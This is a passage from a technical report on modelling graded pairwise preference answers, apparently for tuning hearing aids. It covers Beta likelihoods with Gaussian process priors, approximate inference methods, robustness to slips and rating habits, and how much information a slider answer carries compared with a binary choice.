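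The choice of pairs also affects how well the noise level can be learned. If a session compares setting 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 3 with 4, and so on, without returning to an earlier setting, some set of utilities reproduces every answer exactly, however erratic the wearer is. As ν grows, the marginal likelihood then levels off instead of falling, so the data can't rule out a perfectly consistent wearer. The only evidence of scatter comes from assuming that neighbouring settings have similar utilities. Repeating a few pairs, or closing a loop by comparing setting 1 with setting 3, provides direct evidence. In a session of twenty answers, two or three repeats are probably worth including, although they delay the search for the best setting.

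GPyTorch estimates its scale parameter along with the others and accepts a prior for it. The scale starts at about 1.3, and the software adds 2 to get ν, so ν starts at about 3.3. Placing the same exponential prior directly on the scale favours low values of ν just as strongly, but rules out values below 2.

### Predicting the utilities of new settings

At the peak of the posterior, the slopes of the prior and the likelihood cancel, so f̂ = Kg. Chu and Ghahramani use this to predict the utility of a setting the wearer has never heard: its mean is the sum of its prior covariances with the known settings, each multiplied by the corresponding entry of g. For a pair of new settings, let K_t be their prior covariance matrix and k_t the matrix of their covariances with the known settings. The posterior covariance, in Nielsen's corrected version, is

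K_t − k_tᵀ(I + WK)⁻¹W·k_t.

In the single-answer example, g is 0.67 for v and −0.67 for u. A third setting, w, has a prior covariance of 0.8 with v and zero with u. Its predicted utility is 0.8 × 0.67 = 0.53, which is 1.20 higher than u's. The standard deviation of that difference is 0.77, compared with 0.51 for the difference between v and u. The probability that w is better than u is therefore 94 percent, although the wearer has not heard w.

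The body of Nielsen's thesis gives a general formula for the same covariance, but it has a plus sign where there should be a minus sign. For the difference between v and u, it would give a variance of −0.26. A program that reports negative variances may be using this formula.

### Predicting which option the wearer will choose

For any two settings, let m be the posterior mean of Δ and s its standard deviation. The probability that v really is better is Φ(m/s). The probability that the wearer's next slider answer falls on v's side is lower, because the wearer's answers scatter. For a known Δ, it is the area under the Beta density above 0.5. Since Δ is uncertain, we average that area over its posterior:

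P(y > 0.5) = ∫ [1 − F(0.5; νΦ(z), ν(1 − Φ(z)))]·N(Δ; m, s²) dΔ,

where F is the Beta distribution function and N is the normal density. Nielsen writes this as an integral over two utilities, but only their difference matters, so a one-dimensional integral is enough. It has no closed form, but a numerical rule with five points is accurate enough in the example.

The limits of this formula are a good test of a program. A perfectly consistent wearer, with infinite ν, always places the slider at Φ(z), which is above 0.5 exactly when Δ is positive. The probability must then be Φ(m/s). Jensen, Nielsen and Larsen instead state that the formula reduces to the prediction of the probit model,

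Φ(m/√(2σ² + s²)),

and Nielsen repeats this. But the 2σ² stands for fluctuations that reverse a forced choice, and a perfectly consistent slider user has none. The probit formula belongs to the opposite limit, a ν of zero, where slider answers become forced choices and averaging Φ(z) over the posterior gives the expression with 2σ².

The difference is large in the single-answer example. The table fixes the posterior at m = 1.34 and s = 0.51 and varies only the consistency of the next answer.

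| ν for the next answer | Probability that it favours v |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 81% |
| 10 | 96% |
| Infinite | 99.6% |

The slip probably did not affect the 2011 results. All three probabilities are above one half whenever m is positive, so they predict the same choice, and the simulations counted only wrong predictions. The size of the probability matters when a program uses it to pick the next pair or to decide whether it has enough information to stop.

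A program that recommends a setting should use Φ(m/s), because the recommendation should reflect how well the setting suits the wearer, not how the wearer would answer on a slider. To forecast slider answers, the program should use the integral. Forecasting forced choices requires a σ estimated from forced choices.

### Alternatives to the Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation uses only the shape of the posterior near its peak. Expectation propagation (EP) is instead designed to match the posterior's mean and spread. It approximates the likelihood of each answer with a normal curve. To update one curve, EP removes it from the current approximation, multiplies what remains by the true likelihood of that answer, and chooses a new curve so that the updated approximation has the same mean and variance as this product. It repeats this for all the answers until the curves stop changing.

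With a single answer, EP gets the mean and variance exactly right. The table compares EP with the Laplace approximation and direct numerical integration for the example with an answer of 0.9.

| | Laplace | EP | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of Δ | 1.34 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Standard deviation of Δ | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Probability that v is better | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

The Laplace approximation places Δ slightly too close to zero and is a little overconfident. *On Approximate Inference for Generalized Gaussian Process Models* proves that the two methods differ in a predictable direction for certain likelihoods, and finds that the gap grows with the noise. The Beta likelihood does not satisfy the proof's conditions everywhere, but the example shows the same kind of gap, which is small compared with the uncertainty about ν.

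EP is not guaranteed to converge. It usually behaves well when the log-likelihood is concave, but the Beta log-likelihood is not. EP also requires numerical integrals at every update. The 2013 work found that EP was sensitive to the accuracy of these integrals and had trouble converging with Gauss–Hermite quadrature, a common and fast method. Nielsen considers EP generally better at capturing the bulk of a posterior, but chose the Laplace approximation for comparisons because it is simpler.

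Variational methods choose the normal distribution q(f) that maximises a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood:

average of log p(answers | f) under q − KL(q, prior),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the prior. Where the Laplace approximation takes the slope at the peak, this method averages it over the whole of q. The averages are one-dimensional integrals, because each answer depends only on Δ. The same parameter search can adjust q and ν together, which makes the method convenient in software.

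Variational methods also allow more flexible models. *Chained Gaussian Processes* (2016) gives each shape parameter of a Beta distribution its own Gaussian process, with α = exp(f) and β = exp(g), so both the mean and the scatter can vary freely with the input. This requires a two-dimensional integral for each observation. *Active Assessment of Prediction Services as Accuracy Surface Over Attribute Combinations* (2021) also uses two independent Gaussian processes and a variational fit, to model how accurate a prediction service is for different kinds of input.

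Sampling draws utilities from the posterior without a normal approximation. Nielsen rejected it for live sessions because it is slow and would be exact only if run forever. Speed matters less once the session is over, so sampling is a sensible final check, especially if the wearer gave contradictory answers and the posterior may have several peaks. For binary answers under the probit model, Benavoli describes an efficient method that samples from the exact posterior without rejecting any draws. The method relies on the special form of the probit likelihood, so it does not work for the Beta likelihood.

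### What software offers

The easiest route is still to use single-rating software with the Gaussian process placed on Δ. This makes W diagonal, with one entry per answer, so standard routines apply. In 2012, Houlsby, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues used this technique, which they call a preference kernel, to model binary preferences from many users. They fitted the model with a mixture of EP and variational methods.

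The drawback is that the matrix has one row per comparison instead of one per setting. Nielsen points out that this is computationally demanding when a few settings appear in many comparisons. For example, comparing every pair among 30 settings gives 435 rows instead of 30. For a session of twenty answers, the difference is negligible.

GPML, a toolbox for Matlab and Octave, has a Beta likelihood that works with the Laplace approximation, sampling and leave-one-out methods. Version 4.2 does not support it with EP or either of the toolbox's two variational methods. According to the documentation, sampling is the only method that users can't treat as a black box, and they can't use it with gradient-based maximisation of the marginal likelihood. GPyTorch and GPflow both support variational fitting in Python. Benavoli's tutorial comes with a Python library, prefGP, that has nine models of preferences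 and choices, but none for graded answers.

For a hearing-aid session, the Laplace approximation with damped steps is a good default. It is fast enough to refit after every answer, and its errors are usually smaller than those from a poorly chosen ν.

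## What inconsistent answers do to the fit

The Beta likelihood has a single parameter for inconsistency, ν, so a program that estimates ν treats all inconsistency as scatter. Some inconsistency comes instead from slips and from habits in how people use the scale, and treating it as scatter distorts the estimated utilities.

### One ν for everyone

When a wearer answers the same pair twice, the two answers should differ only by scatter. The square of their difference then averages 2μ(1 − μ)/(ν + 1), which gives a quick estimate of the precision:

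ν + 1 ≈ 2μ(1 − μ)/(average squared difference between repeats).

Answers of 0.7 and 0.8 about the same pair give an estimate of ν ≈ 36. A single repeat is weak evidence, though, because even at ν = 10, two answers about this pair fall within 0.1 of each other about 40 percent of the time.

Sharing one ν between people hides differences in how consistently they answer. Suppose a clinic pools the answers of two wearers, one with ν = 30 and one with ν = 3. A shared ν that matches their average variance is about 6. The model then treats every answer as equivalent to seven forced choices, although each of the consistent wearer's answers is equivalent to 31 and each of the other wearer's to four. A single ν also hides differences within one person if some questions are harder than others, for example if a wearer judges loudness reliably but noise reduction erratically.

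*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which collected people's views on what a robot should do in everyday scenes, had every participant judge the same 20 of its 1,800 scenarios a second time. It then used each person's agreement with their own earlier answers as that person's weight. Unlike a comparison with the majority, this separates careless people from people with unusual tastes. It may still give careless people too much weight, because someone who picks actions at random agrees with their earlier answers on about half of them. With slider answers, giving each person their own ν serves the same purpose and sets the weight at ν + 1.

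### How often people repeat their answers

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people prefer chatbot answers that draw on their personal history. Participants compared two answers on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Ten of them came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

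| Original answer | Same side on repeat | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These figures are low. By comparison, when a moderate preference gives an average slider answer of 0.76, two answers from the same wearer fall on the same side 93 percent of the time at ν = 10 and 76 percent of the time at ν = 3. The 24 mismatches include repeat answers of "about the same" as well as reversals. Ties made up 18 percent of the study's main data, and at that rate 13 or 14 of the mismatches would be ties. Some people may also have changed their minds in three days.

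The stronger answers were more repeatable, as any of the likelihoods in this report would predict, but the 15-percentage-point gap has a standard error of about 11 points. Because agreement was low, the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs. A likelihood makes this filtering unnecessary because it already gives little weight to answers near the middle.

Other judgements can be much steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two language-model outputs were on a five-point scale. When they rated some pairs again after a long delay, in the opposite order, every new rating was within one point of the original. As an attention check, they also rated pairs of identical outputs. Of these 48 ratings, 46 were the top score and none was below 4. Even with no gross slips in 48 ratings, the slip rate could still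 be as high as about 6 percent. A hearing-aid program can run the same check by playing one setting twice. An answer far from 0.5 then reveals a slip or a bias towards one position.

### The cost of one contrary answer

Suppose v is moderately better than u, with an average answer of 0.76, and the wearer answers 0.02. The Beta log density of that answer is about −21 at ν = 10 and −4.7 at ν = 3. A binary model gives the choice of u a log probability of log 0.24, or −1.4. These numbers are not directly comparable, because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. It is fairer to compare how far each falls below its value for a typical answer, here 0.76 on the slider or a choice of v.

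| Model | Contrary answer | Typical answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary probit | −1.43 | −0.27 | 1.15 |
| Beta, ν = 3 | −4.69 | 0.36 | 5.05 |
| Beta, ν = 10 | −21.00 | 1.05 | 22.05 |
| Beta, ν = 30 | −68.99 | 1.62 | 70.61 |

The contrary answer is about 3 times less likely than the typical one under the binary model, and nearly 4 billion times less likely under the Beta likelihood with ν = 10.

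Part of this difference arises because a high ν gives more weight to all answers, including good ones. We can remove that part by counting how many typical answers it takes to cancel one contrary answer. When the choice is between Δ = +1 and Δ = −1, the log-likelihood ratio is ν(2μ − 1)·logit y, so ν scales every answer's contribution equally and doesn't affect the count. An answer of 0.02 cancels 3.4 answers of 0.76, and an answer of 0.001 cancels six. In a binary model, one wrong choice always cancels one right choice.

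The ordered Beta model solves this problem only at the end of the slider, where the ratio was 6.6 to 1 with cut points at ±3. An answer of 0.02 is still scored with the Beta density, which at ν = 10 favours Δ = −1 by about 65 million to one, so a wearer who pushes the slider the wrong way distorts the fit far more by stopping just short of the end than by reaching it.

### When the estimated preference is extreme

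It may seem that the Beta likelihood must always react more violently to contradiction than the probit model. In one limit, it does not. Keep the answer y fixed and let Δ grow in the opposite direction, with z = Δ/(√2σ) as before. The shape parameter β = ν(1 − Φ(z)) then approaches zero, where Γ(β) is close to 1/β, and α approaches ν. The density becomes

p(y) ≈ ν(1 − Φ(z))·y^(ν − 1)/(1 − y).

Only the factor 1 − Φ(z) depends on Δ, and it equals the binary probit probability of choosing u. For large z, its logarithm falls like −z²/2. Both models therefore penalise an extreme Δ in the same way, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the fit.

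The table shows how strongly the contrary answer pulls Δ down when σ = 1, measured by the slope of the log-likelihood with its sign reversed.

| Current Δ | Beta, ν = 10, answer 0.02 | Binary probit, choice of u |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 11.4 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The values in the two columns converge only when the preference is very strong. Most comparisons in a session have a Δ between 0 and 2, where the slider answer's pull is 5 to 20 times the other's. With a logit link, both pulls level off at 1 as Δ grows.

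### When the answer is extreme

As the answer y approaches 0 with Δ fixed, the slope of the Beta log-likelihood contains logit y, which falls without limit, so a single answer can pull the estimate arbitrarily hard. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with a logit link is μ − y, which always lies between −1 and 1. The table compares the two pulls under the logit link at μ = 0.76. The last column multiplies the loss by ν + 1 = 11, to give slider answers the weight they have in the Beta likelihood.

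| Answer | Beta, ν = 10 | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy × 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9.5 | 0.74 | 8.1 |
| 0.001 | 15.0 | 0.76 | 8.3 |
| 0.000001 | 27.6 | 0.76 | 8.4 |

An answer of 0.02 affects the fit about equally under the Beta likelihood and the weighted loss. The two differ in the last fiftieth of the slider, where the handle's position means very little. With cross-entropy and a probit link, an answer's pull on the fit is also bounded as y changes, but it grows with Δ, as it does in the binary probit model.

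### One slip among ten answers

Suppose a wearer compares one pair ten times. The first nine answers are 0.6, 0.65, 0.7, 0.75, 0.75, 0.8, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.9, and the tenth is a slip, at 0.02. The table gives maximum-likelihood estimates with σ = 1 and no prior. The last row uses a mixture, described below, that allows for slips.

| Method | Δ from nine answers | Δ after the slip |
|---|---|---|
| Beta, ν fitted | 1.00 | 0.41 |
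| Beta, ν held at 20 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Cross-entropy | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Beta with 2 percent slips | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the fitted ν falls from 20 to 2.4, and Δ ends up further from the truth than when ν stays at 20. A lower ν makes every answer count for less, the nine good ones as much as the bad one. It also makes extreme answers look normal for a wearer with no strong preference. The prior on ν that guards against underestimating the noise would push the fit further in this direction.

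### A component for slips

The simplest remedy is to assume that a small fraction λ of answers are slips, which fall anywhere on the slider with equal probability:

p(y) = λ + (1 − λ)·Beta(y; νμ, ν(1 − μ)).

Bayes, Bazán and García (2012), in *A New Robust Regression Model for Proportions*, built a regression model on this mixture. The density can never fall below λ, which limits the cost of any answer. The pull of an answer is its ordinary Beta pull multiplied by the probability that it is not a slip,

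(1 − λ)·Beta(y)/(λ + (1 − λ)·Beta(y)).

With λ = 0.02, ν = 10 and μ = 0.76, an answer of 0.4 keeps 88 percent of its pull, 0.3 keeps 57 percent, 0.2 keeps 10 percent and 0.02 keeps practically none. The answer of 0.02 now favours Δ = −1 over Δ = +1 by 24 to 1, compared with about 600 million to 1 under the plain Beta likelihood. Good answers lose some weight too, because they might also be slips. An answer of 0.76 favours Δ = +1 by about 100 to 1, down from 400 to 1, so one ordinary answer still outweighs the slip.

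Bayes and colleagues tested the mixture on simulated data with samples of 50 to 200 answers, of which 2, 5 or 8 percent were outliers. It had less bias and error than the plain Beta model in all 18 combinations of sample size, precision and outlier rate. The test suited the mixture, since the outliers came from a uniform distribution over one end of the scale.

Their regression links the predictors to the overall mean of the answers, slips included. Uniform slips average 0.5, so the slip rate has to shrink as the overall mean approaches 0 or 1. It is 48 percent of its maximum at a mean of 0.76 and 2 percent at 0.99. The regression therefore protects least against slips in lopsided comparisons, where they are easiest to recognise. A preference model should instead use Δ to set only the mean of the Beta component and keep the slip rate λ constant.

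*Mean regression for (0,1) responses via beta scale mixtures* (Otto, Bekker and colleagues, 2026) replaces the uniform component with a second Beta distribution that has the same mean but more variance. This describes a wearer who is distracted but still tends to answer in the right direction. If the second component has a tenth of the precision and a weight of 2 percent, the answer of 0.02 favours Δ = −1 by 48 to 1. Very extreme answers have much less influence than before, but that influence still has no upper limit, so this version suits carelessness better than wrong movements. Otto and colleagues also use the mixture to calculate the probability that each answer is a regular one. A program could use that probability to decide when to repeat a question, which requires one extra answer and resolves most doubtful cases.

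A wearer who confuses the two sounds reports the right strength of preference but for the wrong sound. A model of this error assumes that, with probability λ, the wearer meant the mirrored answer 1 − y. The likelihood ratio for Δ over −Δ from any one answer is then at most (1 − λ)/λ, or 49 to 1 at λ = 0.02.

For binary answers, the same idea gives the lapse model. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) uses a logistic version to learn how much a person values qualities such as helpfulness and humour in a chatbot's answers. It makes the logistic curve infinitely steep, which turns it into a step. Without an allowance for lapses, one wrong answer would permanently rule out the person's true preferences. With a lapse rate of 20 percent, each answer makes every set of preferences that contradicts it nine times less credible relative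 to the others. The model is robust and simple, but it counts a mistake in a near-tie as much as one in a lopsided comparison, even though ordinary noise makes mistakes in near-ties normal.

Slip components have drawbacks. At a slip rate of 2 percent, about two-thirds of twenty-answer sessions contain no slip, so the modeller can't estimate λ from a single session and has to set it in advance or use data from earlier wearers. The posterior can have one peak where an answer is a slip and another where it is genuine, so the search needs several starting points. A wearer who dislikes a setting may also have to say so twice if neighbouring settings suggest it should be good. The uniform component removes the influence of an extreme contrary answer only if νμ is above 1, because otherwise the Beta density is infinite at that end of the scale.

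### Robust Beta regression

Statisticians have also made Beta regression robust without modelling the slips. They multiply each answer's contribution to the slope by a weight that is small if the answer is improbable under the current fit. The usual weight is the density of the answer raised to a small power a. At a = 0 every weight is 1, and the method is ordinary maximum likelihood. A larger a protects more against slips but uses less of the information in good answers. *Robust Inference under the Beta Regression Model* (Ghosh, 2017) introduced an estimator of this type, and *Robust estimation in beta regression via maximum Lq-likelihood* (Ribeiro and Ferrari, 2020) added another and a way to choose a from the data.

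Both estimators can break down when the Beta density is infinite at one end, which happens with slider answers when a comparison is lopsided. Maluf, Ferrari and Queiroz (2022), in *Robust beta regression through the logit transformation*, fixed this by using the density of logit y instead, which is always finite. In the running example with ν = 10 and a = 0.1, an answer of 0.02 receives about 9 percent of the weight of an answer of 0.76. As y approaches 0, the weight falls exponentially in logit y while the raw pull grows only linearly, so their product goes to zero.

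Maluf and colleagues replaced 5 percent of the answers in simulated data sets with outliers. In one scenario the true ν was 148, but the maximum likelihood estimate was about 7. Tests based on maximum likelihood almost always raised a false alarm, when they should have done so 5 percent of the time. Tests based on the new robust estimators did so at most 13 percent of the time. In real data on health insurance in 80 Brazilian cities, including one city with unusually high coverage lowered the maximum likelihood estimate of urbanisation's effect from 4.85 to 3.43. The robust estimate was 4.88 with that city included.

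*Robust inference in inflated beta regression* (Queiroz and Ferrari, 2026) extended the method to data with answers at exactly one end of the scale. In a simulated sample of 100, outliers moved the maximum-likelihood slope from −2.08 to −0.94, while the robust slope was −1.88. Outliers had an even larger effect on the part of the model that predicts end answers, where one coefficient fell from 2.08 to 0.35 under maximum likelihood, compared with 1.75 under the robust method.

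On clean data, the automatic choice of a was nearly always zero, so the protection sacrificed almost no precision. But the smallest samples in these simulations had 40 answers, and the robust estimates were already somewhat more variable at that size. The weighted slopes also do not come from a likelihood for the answers, so combining them with a Gaussian process prior needs extra justification. For one wearer and twenty answers, the uniform slip component is easier to defend because it gives an ordinary posterior. Robust regression better suits a clinic that analyses thousands of answers at once.

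### Centring, contraction and drift

Scale habits change the average answer, which none of these remedies corrects. The 2011 paper reprinted by Nielsen names two habits, centring and contraction. A simple formula for the mean covers both:

μ = (1 − c)/2 + c·Φ((Δ + b)/(√2σ)).

Centring means spreading one's answers around the middle of the scale, regardless of the options. Suppose a program always plays its current best setting as u and a new candidate as v. Most candidates are worse, so most answers should be below 0.5. A wearer who expects to use both halves of the slider equally will shift their answers upwards, which corresponds to a positive b. The program then overrates every new candidate and may abandon a good setting for a worse one. Playing the two settings in random order removes the reason to shift.

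If a wearer simply favours one position, repeating a pair in the opposite order reveals that bias, b. Suppose the answer is 0.8 in one order and 0.35 in the other, or 0.84 and −0.39 on the Φ⁻¹ scale. With c = 1 and σ = 1, half their difference gives Δ = 0.87 and half their sum gives b = 0.32. The first answer alone would have given Δ = 1.19.

Contraction, the habit of staying near the middle, makes c less than 1. With c = 0.5, all average answers lie between 0.25 and 0.75. The parameter ν can't account for this, because it describes scatter around the mean and contraction moves the mean. The problem is also hard to detect from the quality of the fit. Suppose a perfectly consistent wearer with c = 0.5 compares three settings, each better than the last by √2σ. The answers are 0.67 for each neighbouring pair and 0.74 for the outer pair. An ordinary Beta likelihood can match all three to within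 0.035 by shrinking the utility differences to about 38 percent of their true size. The fitted ν would be in the hundreds, so the model would assign high confidence to the wrong differences.

The contraction formula with b = 0 is also the mean of the slip mixture, with 1 − c in place of λ. A method that uses only average answers therefore can't distinguish a wearer who slips half the time from one who moves the slider half as far as expected, but the two are easy to distinguish by the spread of their answers.

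Drift is a change in these habits during a session. After hearing one terrible setting, a wearer may start saving the end of the slider for something equally bad. Nielsen noticed that test subjects spent longer on their first few comparisons than on later ones, which suggests they were still learning the task. Drift makes early and late answers to the same pair disagree, so ν partly absorbs it. But the model assumes independent errors, and drift pushes neighbouring answers in the same direction, so averaging them helps less than the model predicts. Back-to-back repeats miss drift, so it is better to spread repeats over the session. It also helps to play a very good and a very bad setting before the first question.

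### Correcting for personal habits

People differ widely in how they use rating scales. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged aesthetic quality by rating single items from 1 to 5 and by comparing pairs. Their average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of ratings at either end of the scale ranged from 10 to 81 percent. Experts differed less when comparing pairs, though one never declared a tie and another declared one in 25.7 percent of pairs. The rankings derived from comparisons were closer to the group's consensus, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.92, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings.

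A personal link function gives each wearer their own c and b or, for stepped scales, their own saturation points and thresholds. Jensen, Nielsen and Larsen suggested a more flexible option, a mixture of probit curves. For example, an equal mixture of curves with σ = 0.3 and σ = 3 gives an average answer of 0.79 at Δ = 1 and 0.88 at Δ = 3. A single probit curve through the first point would give 0.99 at Δ = 3. If one σ in the mixture is infinite, that curve is flat at 0.5 and the result is the contraction formula.

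The contraction parameter c and the noise scale σ are hard to learn from one short session. For small utility differences, the average answer depends only on their ratio, so contraction can be detected only when one setting is much better than the other. A program that concentrates on good settings makes few such comparisons. A prior based on earlier wearers would help, and fixing c at 1 does little harm if the clinic only needs to find the best setting.

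Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, avoided modelling the habits at all. They compare signals of strength only within one person and use only their order. Suppose a wearer answers 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 about three pairs, and let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be the corresponding utility differences. The likelihood of that order is

exp(s₁)/(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + 1) · exp(s₂)/(exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + 1) · exp(s₃)/(exp(s₃) + 1).

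The 1 in each denominator stands for a tie, which every stated preference must outweigh. With a single comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method with response times, agreement between annotators and simulated scores as the signals of preference strength, but not with sliders. In simulations where each group of answers had its own typical response speed, it matched the Bradley-Terry model with 61 to 83 percent of the data. On a slider, contraction and jumps towards the ends would not affect the method as long as the wearer still puts stronger preferences further out. It would not correct centring, which can move an answer to the wrong side of the middle. Drift would also disturb the order, unless the program ranked early and late answers separately.

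## How much more a graded answer tells than a binary one

Suppose a wearer with ν = 10 compares two settings that are almost equally good. One slider answer then gives as much information as either 11 or 1.6 binary answers, depending on how the wearer arrives at the binary answers.

### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how precisely an answer can locate an unknown parameter. It is the average squared slope of the log-likelihood at the parameter's true value. The information from independent answers adds up, and with many answers the variance of the best estimate is roughly one divided by the total.

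For the Beta likelihood, the slope with respect to the average answer μ is ν[logit y − ψ(α) + ψ(β)]. The bracket is the distance of logit y from its own average, so its average square is the variance of logit y. *Post-selection inference in generalized linear models via parametric programming* (2026) gives that variance as ψ′(α) + ψ′(β), and therefore

information about μ = ν²[ψ′(α) + ψ′(β)].

*Bartlett corrections in beta regression models* (Bayer and Cribari-Neto, 2015) gives the equivalent formula for regression coefficients. At μ = 0.5, the information is about 17 for ν = 3, 44 for ν = 10 and 124 for ν = 30.

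### Two meanings of "binary"

If a binary answer favours v with probability P, its information about μ is

(dP/dμ)²/(P(1 − P)).

A forced choice may have noise of its own and go to v with probability μ. Then P = μ, and the information is 1/(μ(1 − μ)), which is 4 at μ = 0.5. The rule that a slider answer is worth about ν + 1 forced choices depends on this assumption.

Alternatively, the wearer may form the same graded judgement as on a slider but report only which side of 0.5 it falls on. P is then the area under the Beta density above 0.5. P rises much faster than μ because a consistent wearer's judgement rarely falls on the wrong side. The table compares the information in each kind of answer at μ = 0.5.

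| ν | Graded answer | Side of the same judgement | Forced choice with probability μ | Graded answer / side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 5.4 | 4 | 1.81 |
| 3 | 17 | 10 | 4 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 44 | 28 | 4 | 1.60 |
| 30 | 124 | 79 | 4 | 1.58 |

The last column approaches π/2, about 1.57, because logit y is nearly normal when ν is high. A normal measurement with standard deviation s has information 1/s² about its mean. When the mean is zero, the probability of a positive sign changes with the mean at the rate 1/(s√(2π)), so the sign alone has information 4/(2πs²) = 2/(πs²). Near indifference, the sign of a judgement therefore gives almost two-thirds of the information in the full judgement.

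At very low ν, the formula overstates how much information a slider gives. As ν falls to zero, the information in a graded answer approaches 8 at μ = 0.5, although the wearer is in effect making forced choices, which carry 4. The other 4 comes from minute differences in how close the answers are to 0 or 1, which no real slider records.

### Lopsided pairs

Which side a judgement falls on is much less informative when one setting is clearly better. The next table keeps ν at 10 and varies μ.

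| μ | Graded answer | Side of the same judgement | Forced choice with probability μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44 | 28 | 4.0 |
| 0.7 | 55 | 16 | 4.8 |
| 0.8 | 78 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| 0.9 | 176 | 1.7 | 11 |

At μ = 0.9, the slider lands on the wrong side only once in 512 answers. The side is almost always v, so it hardly helps distinguish μ = 0.9 from μ = 0.85. A forced choice with its own noise distinguishes them better because it is wrong one time in ten, and the error rate indicates the strength of the preference.

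The figure of 176 applies when ν is known. Bayer and Cribari-Neto note that the estimates of mean and precision in Beta regression are not independent. Near indifference, this dependence does not reduce the information about μ. But if the program must estimate ν from answers about the same lopsided pair, the information about μ falls from 176 to about 123, which is almost exactly what the average of the answers provides by itself. Answers about other pairs also help to estimate ν, so the loss in a real session should be smaller.

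### Which meaning fits people

A graded answer is at least as informative as the binary answer made by keeping only its side, because discarding part of the data can't add information (the data-processing inequality). This guarantee applies to a forced choice only if people make the choice by forming a graded judgement and discarding its size.

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) compares numerical answers with pairwise choices in seven experiments, each with 100 online workers. Some workers gave each item a number, such as the age of a person in a photograph, and others said which of two items had the higher number. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons. Direct comparisons had fewer errors in all seven tasks. For the areas of circles, the error rates were 6 percent for direct comparisons and 18 percent for converted numbers,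 and for distances between cities they were 17 and 46 percent. For product taglines, where disagreement between workers stood in for error, the rates were closer, at 29 and 31 percent.

Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, reanalysed six of these experiments with a test that assumes no particular choice model. They tested 2,017 direct comparisons against 1,671 converted ones and rejected the hypothesis that both came from the same distribution (p = 0.003).

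These workers scored items one at a time, so a converted comparison contains the errors of two separate scores. A slider between two sounds records the comparison directly, so this problem probably affects it less. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that a forced choice is a slider answer with the size removed. Near indifference at ν = 10, one forced choice would be as informative as one slider answer if forcing the choice made the underlying judgement about a fifth less noisy.

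Shah and colleagues also derived upper and lower limits on the error of the best possible estimates from scores and from comparisons. Both errors shrink in proportion to the number of answers, so which method is better depends on the noise in each and not on the length of the study. The limits for comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000, so they can't be used to work out how much less noisy comparisons must be to give better estimates than scores. Shah and colleagues advise measuring both kinds of noise in a pilot. A hearing clinic could do this by asking about a few pairs twice in each format.

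### Coarse scales

A scale with only a few marks loses some of the slider's advantage. The table shows the same Beta judgement, with ν = 10, rounded to evenly spaced marks.

| Answer format | Information at μ = 0.5 | Information at μ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Side only | 28 | 6.7 |
| 3 marks (u, "about equal", v) | 19 | 39 |
| 5 marks | 36 | 57 |
| 7 marks | 40 | 64 |
| Continuous slider | 44 | 78 |

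When a person is nearly indifferent, adding an "about equal" option makes the answer less informative than asking only which side they prefer, because about 90 percent of the judgements round to the middle. The option helps a great deal when the preference is clear, since it separates moderate preferences from strong ones.

Wilde and colleagues simulated the binary baseline for their robot experiments by giving the slider only three marks and keeping its noise the same. This baseline is a coarser report of the same judgement, so comparing it with the slider does not test whether people choose more reliably than they grade. In these simulations, a strict choice without the middle option did slightly worse than three marks, as one would expect if many of the pairs were lopsided.

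### A guarantee without noise, and errors from a wrong link

Wilde and colleagues prove that, without noise, slider answers never leave a larger worst-case error than forced choices about the same pairs. Suppose the wearer prefers v. A forced choice rules out every set of utilities with Δ below zero. A slider answer leaves only those for which Δ equals the reported fraction of the saturation difference D, or is at least D if the answer is at the end. All of these also satisfy Δ ≥ 0, so the utilities that remain after any number of slider answers are a subset of those that remain after the forced choices. The largest error over a subset can't exceed the largest error over the whole set.

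The proof assumes that the slider model is correct. If the wearer's true link function differs from the assumed one, the slider answers can rule out the true utilities even when the forced choices do not.

With noise, a wrong link produces precise but wrong estimates. Suppose Δ = 1, σ = 1 and ν = 10, but the wearer moves the slider only half as far from the middle as the model predicts. The average answer is then 0.63 instead of 0.76, and the estimate of Δ converges to 0.47. After twenty answers the standard error is 0.12, so the true value is more than four standard errors away. If the wearer instead makes twenty forced choices, choosing v with probability 0.76, the estimate is centred near 1, with a standard error of about 0.43.

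The slider has lower mean squared error than the forced choices for roughly the first twelve answers, and higher error after that. In a short session, the slider's lower noise can outweigh a large bias.

### Choosing the next pair

A program can use the same ideas to decide which two settings to play next. The expected information gain of a question is the average reduction in uncertainty about the utilities that its answer will bring, usually measured in bits. It equals the uncertainty about the answer minus the part that would remain even if the program knew the utilities. For a forced choice, with m and s the current mean and standard deviation of Δ, it is

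gain = h(Φ(m/√(2σ² + s²))) − average of h(Φ(Δ/(√2σ))),

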